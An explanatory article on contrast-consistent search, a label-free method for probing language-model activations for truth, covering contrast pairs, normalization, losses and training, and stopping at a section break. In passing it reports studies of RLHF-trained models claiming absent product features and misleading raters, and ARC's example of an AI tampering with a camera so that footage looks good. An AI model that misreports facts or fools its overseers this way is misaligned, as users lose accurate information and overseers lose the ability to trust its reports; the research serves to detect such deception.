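# Contrast-consistent search for finding truth directions without labels

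## The problem the method was meant to solve

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activity to separate true answers from false ones. The training uses no examples labelled true or false, and it ignores the text the model would produce. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, presented CCS as a first step towards recovering knowledge from a model's internal activity when people cannot rely on its output. The six models they tested, including T5 and GPT-J, are small and old by 2026 standards.

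### Activations, directions and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands long, for every token. This list is the token's activation at that layer, which many papers call a "hidden state". Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below. In a model that writes text, a final step uses the last layer's activations to give every possible next token a probability. The activations at a given layer must contain whatever the model has computed about its input by that point, but they have no labels showing which numbers represent what.

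Single numbers in an activation seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a list of numbers the same length as the activation. Projecting the activation onto it means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the result is high for texts with some property and low for texts without it, the direction encodes the property. For example, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes a direction for correct answers from an average over fifty labelled examples, then scores each candidate answer with a single projection. The direction reaches 0.69 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

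A linear probe adds a constant, the bias, to the projection and then applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. For an activation φ, a direction θ and a bias b, the probe's probability is σ(θ·φ + b).

Suppose a toy model's activations have three numbers, and a probe for "this statement is true" has direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) and bias −0.5. One statement has the activation (2, −1, 0.5). Its projection is 0.6 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1) + 0 × 0.5 = 2.0. Adding the bias gives 1.5, and the sigmoid of that is about 0.82, so the probe rates the statement as probably true. Another statement has the activation (−1, 1, 3). Its projection is −1.4, adding the bias gives −1.9, and the sigmoid of that is about 0.13, so the probe rates it as probably false. The third entry has no effect on either result because the direction has a zero there, so activations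 can differ enormously without changing a given probe's output.

Researchers usually find the direction θ and the bias b by supervised learning. They label texts as true or false, then use logistic regression to fit θ and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The language model does not change. CCS trains a probe of the same form and differs only in the source of its training signal.

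### How a model can output a falsehood and still carry the answer

Burns and colleagues start from a mismatch between truth and training objectives. Truth is a useful feature for many tasks, so a model may well learn to represent it during training, but the same training can reward false output.

In the simplest case, a model that learns to predict human text also learns to predict human mistakes. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer that is likely under the training text an "imitative falsehood", and *TruthfulQA* contains 817 questions they wrote to provoke such answers. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and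 the largest models in a family generally did worst. Lin and colleagues contrast these errors with GPT-3's answer to 1241 × 123, which was 14812 (the product is 152,643). The model had not learned to multiply, so searching its activations would probably not reveal the product. The mirror question is a better candidate for such a search, because a model trained on enough text to reproduce the superstition has probably also been trained on text that identifies it as one. However, Lin and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, and they warned that it would be hard to decide whether a model really "knows" an answer it fails to give.

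Training on human ratings creates a different pressure, because raters can reward only what looks right to them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect with a simulated shopping assistant that had private information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. Before RLHF for user satisfaction, the model claimed that an absent feature was present in 11.8% of cases. Afterwards, it did so in 67.9%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it, although they estimated its beliefs from token probabilities, not activations.

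The evidence that RLHF teaches models to fool careful raters is weaker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. After RLHF, the raters approved wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer, and that the reward model's input did not include the story. When they fixed this in one of the settings and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human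 feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But the 24-point increase is not a good guide to how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

None of this shows that the right answer is in the activations. Latent knowledge is information about the right answer that is present in the activations, whether or not the model's output reports it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a stricter version of this. It defines knowledge of a question as the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. A model has "hidden" knowledge if a score built from its internal computations beats every score built from its output probabilities. In three open models of seven to nine billion parameters, a linear probe beat the best output score by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for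 Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

In a starker example from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A linear probe on its activations still scored 0.96 at ranking valid conclusions above invalid ones, where 0.5 is chance. Most of that signal was also present in the model's output probabilities, but a badly placed threshold between yes and no hid it, so a useless answer need not mean that the information is available only in the activations. Both studies trained their probes on labelled examples. They show that the right answer can be present and readable, as CCS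 requires, but don't show whether it can be found without labels.

### Why labels do not settle the matter

Labels come from people, which works for subjects like arithmetic or zoology where people know the answers. If nobody knows the answer to a question, people can't label it reliably, and a probe trained on their best guesses learns to reproduce those guesses.

Training on easy questions and applying the result to hard ones could fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted footage looks good. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look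 good. To predict that footage correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to get that information out of the system.

Suppose people attach a question-answering component, the "reporter", and train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure what happened. Two different reporters would fit the training data perfectly. One, the direct translator, expresses the system's own representation of the vault in human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. They give identical answers on every training scene and differ only when the person would be fooled, which is when the answer matters. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces the errors.

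The same worry applies to a supervised probe. A direction for "people would call this true" fits human-written labels at least as well as a direction for "this is true". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that a probe trained without labels doesn't need to assume that the model's truth-values agree with those of human annotators. Removing the labels removes one reason for the probe to learn the human simulator, but the probe could still learn it. This difficulty comes up again in Burns's argument about models that know more than people do.

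### The task and the idea

Burns and colleagues start with a trained language model and a set of yes-no questions, each with a well-defined answer. The questions may be procedural ("Is 22+59=237?") or factual ("Are cats mammals?"), and any two mutually exclusive answers can replace yes and no. The goal is to answer every question correctly using only the model's activations on text. The result is a probe that can also answer new questions.

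The setup assumes that the activations contain the answers, meaning that a supervised probe trained on them with correct labels would do well. This requires the model to be able to evaluate whether the input is true, and to actually do so while processing the text. Burns and colleagues say it is not clear when these conditions hold.

"Unsupervised" describes how the probe learns. Its training uses no labels, and it uses no model outputs either, because the outputs of a model trained to imitate human text inherit that text's limits. The rest of the method still involves a good deal of human judgment. People choose the questions, make sure they have definite answers, write between 8 and 13 prompt wordings for each dataset, and pick the answer words, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for reviews. Burns and colleagues used labels to balance each dataset so that both answers were equally common.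 They also used test labels to decide which of the probe's two groups of answers to read as "true", though they sketch a way to do this without labels. Some of the language models had themselves been trained on labelled data. UnifiedQA, for instance, was fine-tuned on question answering.

CCS uses a logical constraint in place of labels. When a question is written out with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", one version is true and the other false, even if nobody knows which. A probe that tracks truth should therefore give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1, for every question in the set. Most features of a text do not behave like this. Both versions are about animals and both are short, so a probe for topic or length would return nearly the same number for each. The answer word does differ between the versions, so the method has to remove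 its effect before the search begins. CCS then looks for a direction that gives one version a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0, using a loss that penalizes any other result. The method depends on few features other than truth passing this test, as Burns and colleagues expect.

### A worst-case problem and an empirical one

Burns and colleagues describe their aim as close to that of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The goal in both cases is to find out what a model knows when people cannot check it. The CCS paper and ARC's report both cover only clear-cut questions and set aside borderline cases in much the same way, but they differ in what counts as a solution.

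ARC wants to solve alignment "in the worst case". Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it would fail. If the situation is coherent, even if it is unlikely, they reject the strategy and the builder starts again. They do this because they think a method that works for human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another.

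CCS would lose that game, because a breaker could simply describe a model in which truth is not a direction, or in which some other feature takes opposite values on the two answers just as consistently. Burns and colleagues treat the problem as an empirical one on which current models allow progress. They ask whether real networks happen to represent truth in a form simple enough to find, and they measure how often the probe is right. They can measure this only on questions whose answers people already know.

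From experiments on six models and ten datasets they drew these claims:

- CCS is more accurate than zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question without examples and taking the answer it rates more probable. The average margin is about 4 percentage points.
- Its accuracy depends less on how the prompt is worded.
- It stays accurate when a misleading prompt makes the model's own answers worse.
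- A probe trained on one task works on others, including tasks with different answer words.
- Truth is a salient feature, one along which activations vary a lot, so that a little unlabelled data or a simpler statistical method is often enough to find it.

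## Building the contrast pairs and removing the answer word

A contrast pair consists of two versions of a question, one for each possible answer. The probe's only input is the model's activations on these texts, so their wording limits what the probe can find.

Suppose a film review reads "Dull from start to finish." In the wording that Burns and colleagues give as an illustration, the pair is:

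- Q: Is the sentiment of "Dull from start to finish." positive or negative? A: positive
- Q: Is the sentiment of "Dull from start to finish." positive or negative? A: negative

The text ending in "positive" is false and the one ending in "negative" is true. The model processes each text separately, and the researchers record its activations. The texts are identical up to the last word, so any difference between the two final activations must come from that word and how it fits the text before it.

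Either half of a pair can come first. In some of the film-review prompts, the first half ends in "negative". The order only has to stay the same across a dataset, because normalization treats all the first halves as one group and all the second halves as another.

### Other tasks as two-answer questions

Reviews already have two possible labels, but AG News sorts its articles into four topics, so Burns and colleagues cut the choice down to two. For each article, they pick a wrong topic at random, then randomly decide whether the right one will be "choice 1" or "choice 2". The prompt lists both topics and asks which one fits. One half of the pair ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". They do the same for DBpedia, which has 14 categories.

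A textual entailment prompt gives one passage, asks whether it implies another, and ends in "yes" or "no". Some story-completion prompts give four sentences of a story and two possible endings, then end with the number of one of those endings.

| Dataset | Question | Typical answers | Prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is this film review positive or negative? | negative / positive | 13 |
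| Amazon | Is this product review positive or negative? | negative / positive | 11 |
| AG News | Which of two topics does this article have? | choice 1 / choice 2 | 8 |
| DBpedia | Which of two categories does this text belong to? | choice 1 / choice 2 | 8 |
| RTE | Does this passage imply that one? | yes / no | 11 |
| QNLI | Does this paragraph contain the answer to a question? | yes / no | 5 |
| BoolQ | A yes-no question about a passage | yes / no | 10 |
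| COPA | Which of two events is the likelier cause or effect? | two short sentences | 10 |
| Story Cloze | Which of two endings fits the story? | choice 1 / choice 2 | 9 |
| PIQA | Which of two solutions to a practical problem works? | two full sentences | 11 |

Burns and colleagues use several wordings for each dataset because a model's accuracy can change with the wording, and they average over all of them unless they state otherwise. Most of the wordings come from an existing public collection, and some of these use different answer words from those in the table. Burns and colleagues list only five wordings for QNLI, although elsewhere they state a minimum of eight.

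The two halves of a pair are competing answers, and often neither is the grammatical negation of the other, as with "choice 1" and "choice 2". The method only requires that exactly one answer is right. This is easy to ensure with "Are cats mammals?" and harder with a news article about a trade dispute, which might fit both "business" and "world politics". In COPA, both events could have happened, so the half with the more likely event counts as true.

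Other researchers use real negations. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* gives "Grass is green." and "Grass is not green." as an example of a valid pair. In this pair, the unwanted difference between the halves is the word "not" instead of the answer word.

In PIQA and many of the COPA prompts, the answers are whole sentences that change from question to question. The two halves of a pair therefore differ in vocabulary, length and tone as well as in truth, and a simple correction can't remove these differences because they aren't consistent across the dataset.

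Burns and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset, with equal numbers of each answer. COPA has only 500 examples, so they used all of them. They used 60% of each sample for training and 40% for testing, which gives 600 training and 400 test questions for most datasets, and 3,800 test questions overall. Each question appears in every wording for its dataset, and by default a single probe trains on all the wordings.

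### Which activation the probe uses

The probe uses only one activation from each text, by default that of the last token at the last layer.

In a decoder-only model such as GPT-J, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The question's tokens therefore have identical activations in both halves of a pair. The halves begin to differ at the answer, and only the last token's activation can reflect the complete text. In encoder-only models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, every token's activation can reflect the whole text, but Burns and colleagues use the last token's activation here too. Both kinds of model receive the question and answer as one text, usually separated by a line break for GPT-J and a special separator token for RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

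T5, UnifiedQA and T0 are encoder-decoder models. The encoder, a stack of layers that reads the input, passes its results to a second stack, the decoder, which produces the output. This leaves two places to take activations from, and each needs a different arrangement of the text:

- To use the encoder's activations, the researchers give the encoder the question together with the answer and leave the decoder's input empty.
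- To use the decoder's activations, they give the encoder the question alone and put the answer into the decoder.

If the encoder received only the question, its activations would be the same for both halves of a contrast pair, leaving nothing to compare. Burns and colleagues tried both encoder and decoder activations and kept whichever generally gave CCS a lower training loss, which required no labels. They used the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0.

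They chose the last layer for simplicity. When they trained probes at every second layer, the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA gave higher accuracy than the last. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also found that CCS's accuracy varied significantly by layer and reported the best layer for each benchmark. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested CCS at the layer where it did best on an ordinary set of maths problems.

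Picking a layer by its accuracy requires labels. This is fine for measuring how well CCS can do, but it makes the results a somewhat optimistic guide to how CCS would do on questions that nobody can answer. For those questions, people would have to fix the layer in advance, use one chosen on questions with known answers, or choose it by the loss, as Burns and colleagues did for the encoder and decoder.

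The choice of token also matters. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* compares the answer token with a full stop right after it, using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B and 30 random starting points for each probe. On a dataset of simple comparisons, CCS averaged 100% accuracy at the answer and 91% at the full stop. On SNLI, an entailment dataset, it averaged 71% at the answer and 85% at the full stop, and the results at the answer varied more between starting points. On IMDB, both positions gave 87%. Neither position is reliably better. Burns and colleagues also tried a prompt that puts the whole review after the answer word.

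### Subtracting the average of each half

Training CCS on the raw activations would probably fail. The two halves of each pair end in different words, and the last token's activation strongly encodes that word. A direction that is high for "positive" and low for "negative" would give the two halves of every pair probabilities near 1 and 0. These add up to 1, as the method requires, but the probe would classify every review as positive.

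Normalization removes this direction before training. Write φ(xᵢ⁺) for the activation of question i with the first answer and φ(xᵢ⁻) for its activation with the second. Let μ⁺ be the average of φ(xᵢ⁺) over all the questions, and μ⁻ the average of φ(xᵢ⁻). The normalized activations are:

φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(xᵢ⁻) = φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻

Burns and colleagues do this separately for each prompt wording.

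A toy model with two numbers per activation shows the effect. Axis 1 encodes the answer word, with +5 for text ending in "yes" and −5 for text ending in "no". Axis 2 encodes truth, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The right answer is "yes" for half the questions.

| Right answer | "Yes" half, raw | "No" half, raw | "Yes" half, normalized | "No" half, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
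| yes | (5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| no | (5, −1) | (−5, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

The average of the "yes" halves is (5, 0), because they all have 5 on axis 1 and their truth values on axis 2 cancel. The average of the "no" halves is (−5, 0). Subtracting each average from its own half makes axis 1 zero everywhere and leaves axis 2 unchanged, so the two halves of a pair now differ only in truth. The averages have to be separate because the average of all the texts together is (0, 0), and subtracting that would change nothing.

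Normalization needs a group of questions because the average of a single activation is that activation, so subtracting it leaves zero. When Burns and colleagues test a probe on a different dataset from the one it trained on, they normalize the new dataset with its own averages. Applying a trained probe to a new task therefore requires a batch of questions from that task, but not their answers.

A model may represent "yes" a little differently after a question about cats than after a long legal passage, and subtracting an average removes only the part that stays constant across inputs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) note in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that normalization only partly removes the difference between the answer words.

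Burns and colleagues also scale the activations, though this step is optional. They divide each half's activations by a single number, calculated from the average size of that half's activations and the number of entries in each activation vector. This changes the overall size of the activations but not their directions. They call scaling less essential than subtracting the average and expect that many other ways of scaling would work. Farquhar and colleagues instead divide each half by its standard deviation.

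### When one answer is more common

The toy example relied on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Suppose instead that "yes" is right for three out of four questions. The average truth value of the "yes" halves is then (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and normalization subtracts this average along with the answer word. The "yes" half of a question then has a truth value of 0.5 if "yes" is right and −1.5 if it is wrong.

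More generally, if "yes" is right for a share p of the questions, the average truth value of the "yes" halves is 2p − 1. Subtracting this average leaves 2(1 − p) where "yes" is right and −2p where it is wrong. Their variance, 4p(1 − p), measures how much signal is left for a label-free method to find.

| Share of "yes" answers | "Yes" half where "yes" is right | "Yes" half where "yes" is wrong | Variance left |
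|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | no such questions | 0 |

If "yes" is right for 75% of the questions, the truth values still have the correct signs after normalization, so the signal is usable. But questions with the more common answer now lie closer to the dividing line at zero. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 were added to the truth values, about 16% of the "yes" halves where "yes" is right would land on the wrong side of zero, compared with 0.1% of those where it is wrong. With balanced answers, the figure would be about 2% for both. At 99%, any realistic amount of noise would hide the signal for questions with the common answer. At 100%, truth doesn't vary among the "yes" halves or among the "no" halves, so normalization removes it along with the answer word.

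Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by using labels to balance their datasets, but some kinds of question don't need labels for this. If a prompt offers two numbered choices, randomly shuffling them makes "choice 1" right about half the time, even if nobody knows which choices are right. This does not work for plain yes-no questions, because "yes" always asserts the same claim.

The toy model also doesn't fully explain how CCS behaves in tests on maths solutions. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS still worked when every training solution was incorrect, but did much worse when every one was correct.

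### Features that flip with the answer

Normalization removes only what is the same across all the "yes" halves or all the "no" halves, so features other than truth can remain. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with prompts in which a character, Alice, gives an opinion. Suppose each question in the toy example now includes Alice's opinion of the answer, chosen at random. Axis 3 is +2 if the text's answer agrees with hers and −2 if it disagrees.

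| Right answer | Alice's answer | "Yes" half, normalized | "No" half, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | (0, 1, 2) | (0, −1, −2) |
| yes | no | (0, 1, −2) | (0, −1, 2) |
| no | yes | (0, −1, 2) | (0, 1, −2) |
| no | no | (0, −1, −2) | (0, 1, 2) |

Normalization doesn't remove Alice's opinion, for the same reason that it doesn't remove truth. Alice answers "yes" to half the questions, so her opinion averages zero and there is nothing to subtract. Her opinion also has opposite values within every pair, as truth does. A probe that reads axis 2 answers all four questions correctly, while a probe that reads axis 3 gives Alice's answers, two of which are correct. The unlabelled activations don't show which axis is truth, and axis 3 is easier to find because its values are larger.

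The pairing rules out a feature that both halves share, even without normalization. Let a fourth axis be +3 for questions about animals and −3 for all others. If half the questions are about animals, normalization leaves these values unchanged. Both halves of "Are cats mammals?" have +3, so a probe that reads this axis gives each half a probability of about 0.95. These add up to about 1.9, when they should add up to 1. For a question on another subject, the two probabilities add up to about 0.1.

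Features that flip with the answer also occur in ordinary data, where nobody has added a distraction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* computes the directions along which the two halves of the COPA pairs differ most consistently. The top direction picked the right answer 53% of the time, little better than guessing. It seemed to follow whether an event was pleasant or unpleasant, a difference that was stronger in these pairs than the difference in truth. For a prompt about a host who served dinner, the activation projected to 3.2 when the guests went hungry and −2.3 when the guests were gracious. The next direction picked the right answer 70% of the time, while CCS probes averaged 59% on the same data.

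### How a shared feature can still interfere

The pairing does not always rule out features that both halves share, though it should. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half their prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both halves of each pair. Many of the probes still learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed".

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how this can happen in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A model may have one direction for the added word, another for the answer word, and a third for the combination of the two. In the toy model, suppose the value along this third direction is +1 for the "yes" half of a "Banana" question and −1 for the "no" half, with the signs reversed for a "Shed" question. The average over all the "yes" halves is zero, so normalization leaves the direction in place, and the two halves of every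 pair still have opposite values. A probe that reads this direction answers "yes" to every "Banana" question and "no" to every "Shed" question.

Truth has the same structure. In the film-review task, both halves of a contrast pair contain the review, and each half is true if its answer word matches the review's sentiment. If a model never combined the answer word with the rest of the text, it would have no truth direction for CCS to find.

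### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues designed cluster normalization to deal with these distractions. It changes which activations go into each average:

1. For each pair, average the activations of its two halves.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters with similar averages, using an algorithm that does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.
3. Within each cluster, normalize the first halves and the second halves separately, so that each group has an average of zero and a variance of one.
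4. Train CCS or another label-free probe on the result.

Suppose the clusters separate the "Banana" questions from the "Shed" questions. In the "Banana" cluster, every "yes" half has +1 on the combination axis, so the average is +1 and subtracting it leaves zero. Truth still varies within the cluster, so the subtraction doesn't remove it. Alice's opinion is removed in the same way if one cluster holds the questions where her answer is "yes" and another holds those where it is "no". Averaging the two halves cancels axis 3, but the sentence with her opinion appears in both halves, so the average can still reflect it.

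The main experiments used Mistral 7B and film reviews, with activations from a layer three quarters of the way through the model. Laurito and colleagues trained 50 probes for each setting and compared CCS with a simpler label-free method, which uses the direction of greatest variation in the normalized difference between the two halves (the top principal component). The supervised ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained with the correct labels.

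| Distraction | Probe | Standard normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalization was used only in training, and every probe was tested on activations with the standard normalization. The gains therefore come from better directions, not from an easier test.

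The result for random words is convincing. Both methods improve from nearly random guessing to around 0.8, and the other five models mostly show the same pattern. The result for Alice's opinion is harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues credit the gain to the removal of her opinion, but with standard normalization only a few of the Mistral probes had picked it up, and most were close to random. The top principal component barely improved, and with another model, Phi-2, cluster normalization made the probes worse. Something other than removing Alice's opinion may account for part of CCS's gain.

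The method also assumes that clustering the averages does not separate questions by their right answer. Truth is +1 in one half of a pair and −1 in the other, so it should cancel in the average. Laurito and colleagues write that this assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. It could fail for film reviews, because both halves contain the review and the average could reflect whether the review is positive. If the clusters split positive reviews from negative ones, every question in a cluster would have the same right answer, and normalization would remove truth, as in the toy example with 100% "yes" answers.

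Cluster normalization does not help when there is no separate distraction to remove. On a set of true and false claims about the world, CCS averaged 0.66 with standard normalization and 0.65 with cluster normalization. Adding a preamble about a careful professor raised both averages to 0.76, so the probes were just as sensitive to the prompt with either method.

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization on maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained two solutions and a remark that a professor had given the answer from one of them, chosen at random. Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal-component probe. They did not investigate why, but the form of the distraction may be part of the reason. Alice's opinion is always one of two words, which makes it easy to sort the reviews into two groups. The professor's answer is a number that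 changes from problem to problem, and the prompts where it matches the first solution have no wording in common.

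## The probe, its loss and how it gives an answer

After normalization, each question has two activations: φ̃(x⁺) for the text with the first answer and φ̃(x⁻) for the text with the second. CCS puts both through the same linear probe, with direction θ and bias b:

p⁺ = σ(θ·φ̃(x⁺) + b)

p⁻ = σ(θ·φ̃(x⁻) + b)

Burns and colleagues interpret p⁺ as the probability that the text with the first answer is true, and p⁻ as the same for the second. For a yes-no question, the first answer is usually "yes" and the second "no". Training searches for a θ and b that make p⁺ and p⁻ behave like the probabilities of two answers, exactly one of which is right.

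### The two losses

A loss is a number that training is meant to make as small as possible. CCS adds two losses for each pair and averages the sums over all pairs in the training set.

The consistency loss, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), this happens only when the sigmoid's two inputs are exact opposites, such as 2 and −2.

The confidence loss is min(p⁺, p⁻)², the square of the smaller probability. It is 0 when either probability is 0.

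| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For the pair (0.9, 0.2), the probabilities add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 too much, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04.

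Either loss alone has a useless solution. A probe with every entry of θ and the bias set to zero has zero consistency loss, but it gives every text a probability of 0.5. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* describes a less obvious way to get the same result. Training sets for probes often contain fewer texts than an activation has entries. There are then directions along which every training text projects to exactly zero, so a probe can have a long θ and still output 0.5 for all of them.

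With the confidence loss alone, the probe could get a loss near 0 by learning a very negative bias. Every text would then get a probability near 0, so the probe would reject both answers to every question. Adding the losses together removes both shortcuts, since (0.5, 0.5) then has a loss of 0.25 and (0, 0) has a loss of 1.

A probe that gives every text the same probability p has a total loss of (2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1. This is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. A trained probe with an average loss above 0.20 therefore does worse on this loss than a probe that always outputs 0.4.

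Both formulas describe a pattern in pairs of numbers, and neither contains a term for truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that features other than truth can also reach a loss of zero.

### What the confidence loss enforces

Burns and colleagues introduce the confidence loss to prevent the 0.5 solution, and they also interpret it as the law of excluded middle, "every statement must be either true or false". By itself, the loss only requires that at least one answer be false, so that the two are never both true, which is closer to the law of non-contradiction. It does not enforce excluded middle, because it is also zero for (0, 0), where both answers count as false, and for (0, 0.5), where the second answer counts as neither true nor false.

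The consistency loss alone doesn't enforce the law of excluded middle either, because it allows both probabilities to be 0.5. The two losses together do, because if both are zero, one probability must be 0 and the other 1. The probe then labels one text in each pair definitely true and the other definitely false. So the paper's interpretation fits the total loss, not the confidence loss on its own. Tests with each loss removed show that the confidence loss does more than prevent the 0.5 solution, which matters for explaining why simpler methods do almost as well as CCS.

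The total loss penalizes even justified uncertainty. If the activations contain no information about whether a coin landed heads, the sensible probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which give a loss of 0.25. Moving to (0.7, 0.3) reduces the loss to 0.09 and moving to (0.9, 0.1) reduces it to 0.01, whichever way the coin landed. In an online comment, Burns wrote that the confidence loss "doesn't seem like quite what we want" and welcomed attempts to improve it.

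Another problem is easier to fix. The confidence loss depends on how close the smaller probability is to 0, and ignores how close the larger one is to 1. This favours low probabilities in general. For example, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the first costs 0.05 and the second 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this bias. In 2023 they proposed a symmetric version of the confidence loss:

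min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

With this version, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) both have a loss of 0.02. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.20, as does one that always outputs 0.6, and (1, 1) and (0, 0) both have a loss of 1. Farquhar and colleagues used the symmetric loss in all their experiments, and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* uses it too. The symmetric version still needs the consistency loss, because a probe that gives every text a probability of 1 now has a confidence loss of zero, as does one that gives every text a probability of 0.

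*A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) removes the consistency loss from its version of the method. Its probe ends in a softmax, a function that forces the probabilities to add up to 1, so there is no inconsistency to penalize.

### Training the probe

Burns and colleagues begin with a random θ of length 1. They append a 1 to every activation so that the bias b becomes an extra entry of θ. The AdamW optimizer then adjusts every entry of θ to lower the average loss, based on how the loss would change if that entry changed slightly. They train for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. They set the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, to 0.01 because this consistently led to a low loss.

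Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from different random starts and keep the version with the lowest loss. Training is quick because the probe has only one adjustable number for each entry in the activation, plus the bias. They say that nonlinear probes can work as well, but they use linear ones.

The sigmoid gets close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them, so training can keep lowering the loss by making θ longer. If the inputs to the sigmoid are 2 for one text and −2 for the other, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is about 0.014. Doubling every entry of the probe changes the inputs to 4 and −4, the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02, and the loss to about 0.0003. The probe's direction and all its answers stay the same. AdamW limits this growth through weight decay, which pulls the entries slightly towards zero at each step.

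The random start can affect which probe training produces. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, all 30 probes for Amazon reviews were 94% accurate at the answer token. On SNLI, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, with a median of 86%.

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) used cosine similarity to compare the directions that 20 CCS probes found on the same data. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over five datasets, it was 0.88 for the decoder of a small UnifiedQA model and 0.53 for GPT-Neo, on which CCS does little better than chance for most of these datasets. So where CCS works well, different probes tend to find similar directions, though rarely the same one.

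Keeping the run with the lowest loss out of ten helps if that run also tends to be accurate. A low loss doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the loss measures only the pattern of the probabilities. For example, a probe that gives (0, 1) to every question whose right answer is "yes" and (1, 0) to every other question has a loss of zero but is always wrong.

### From two probabilities to one answer

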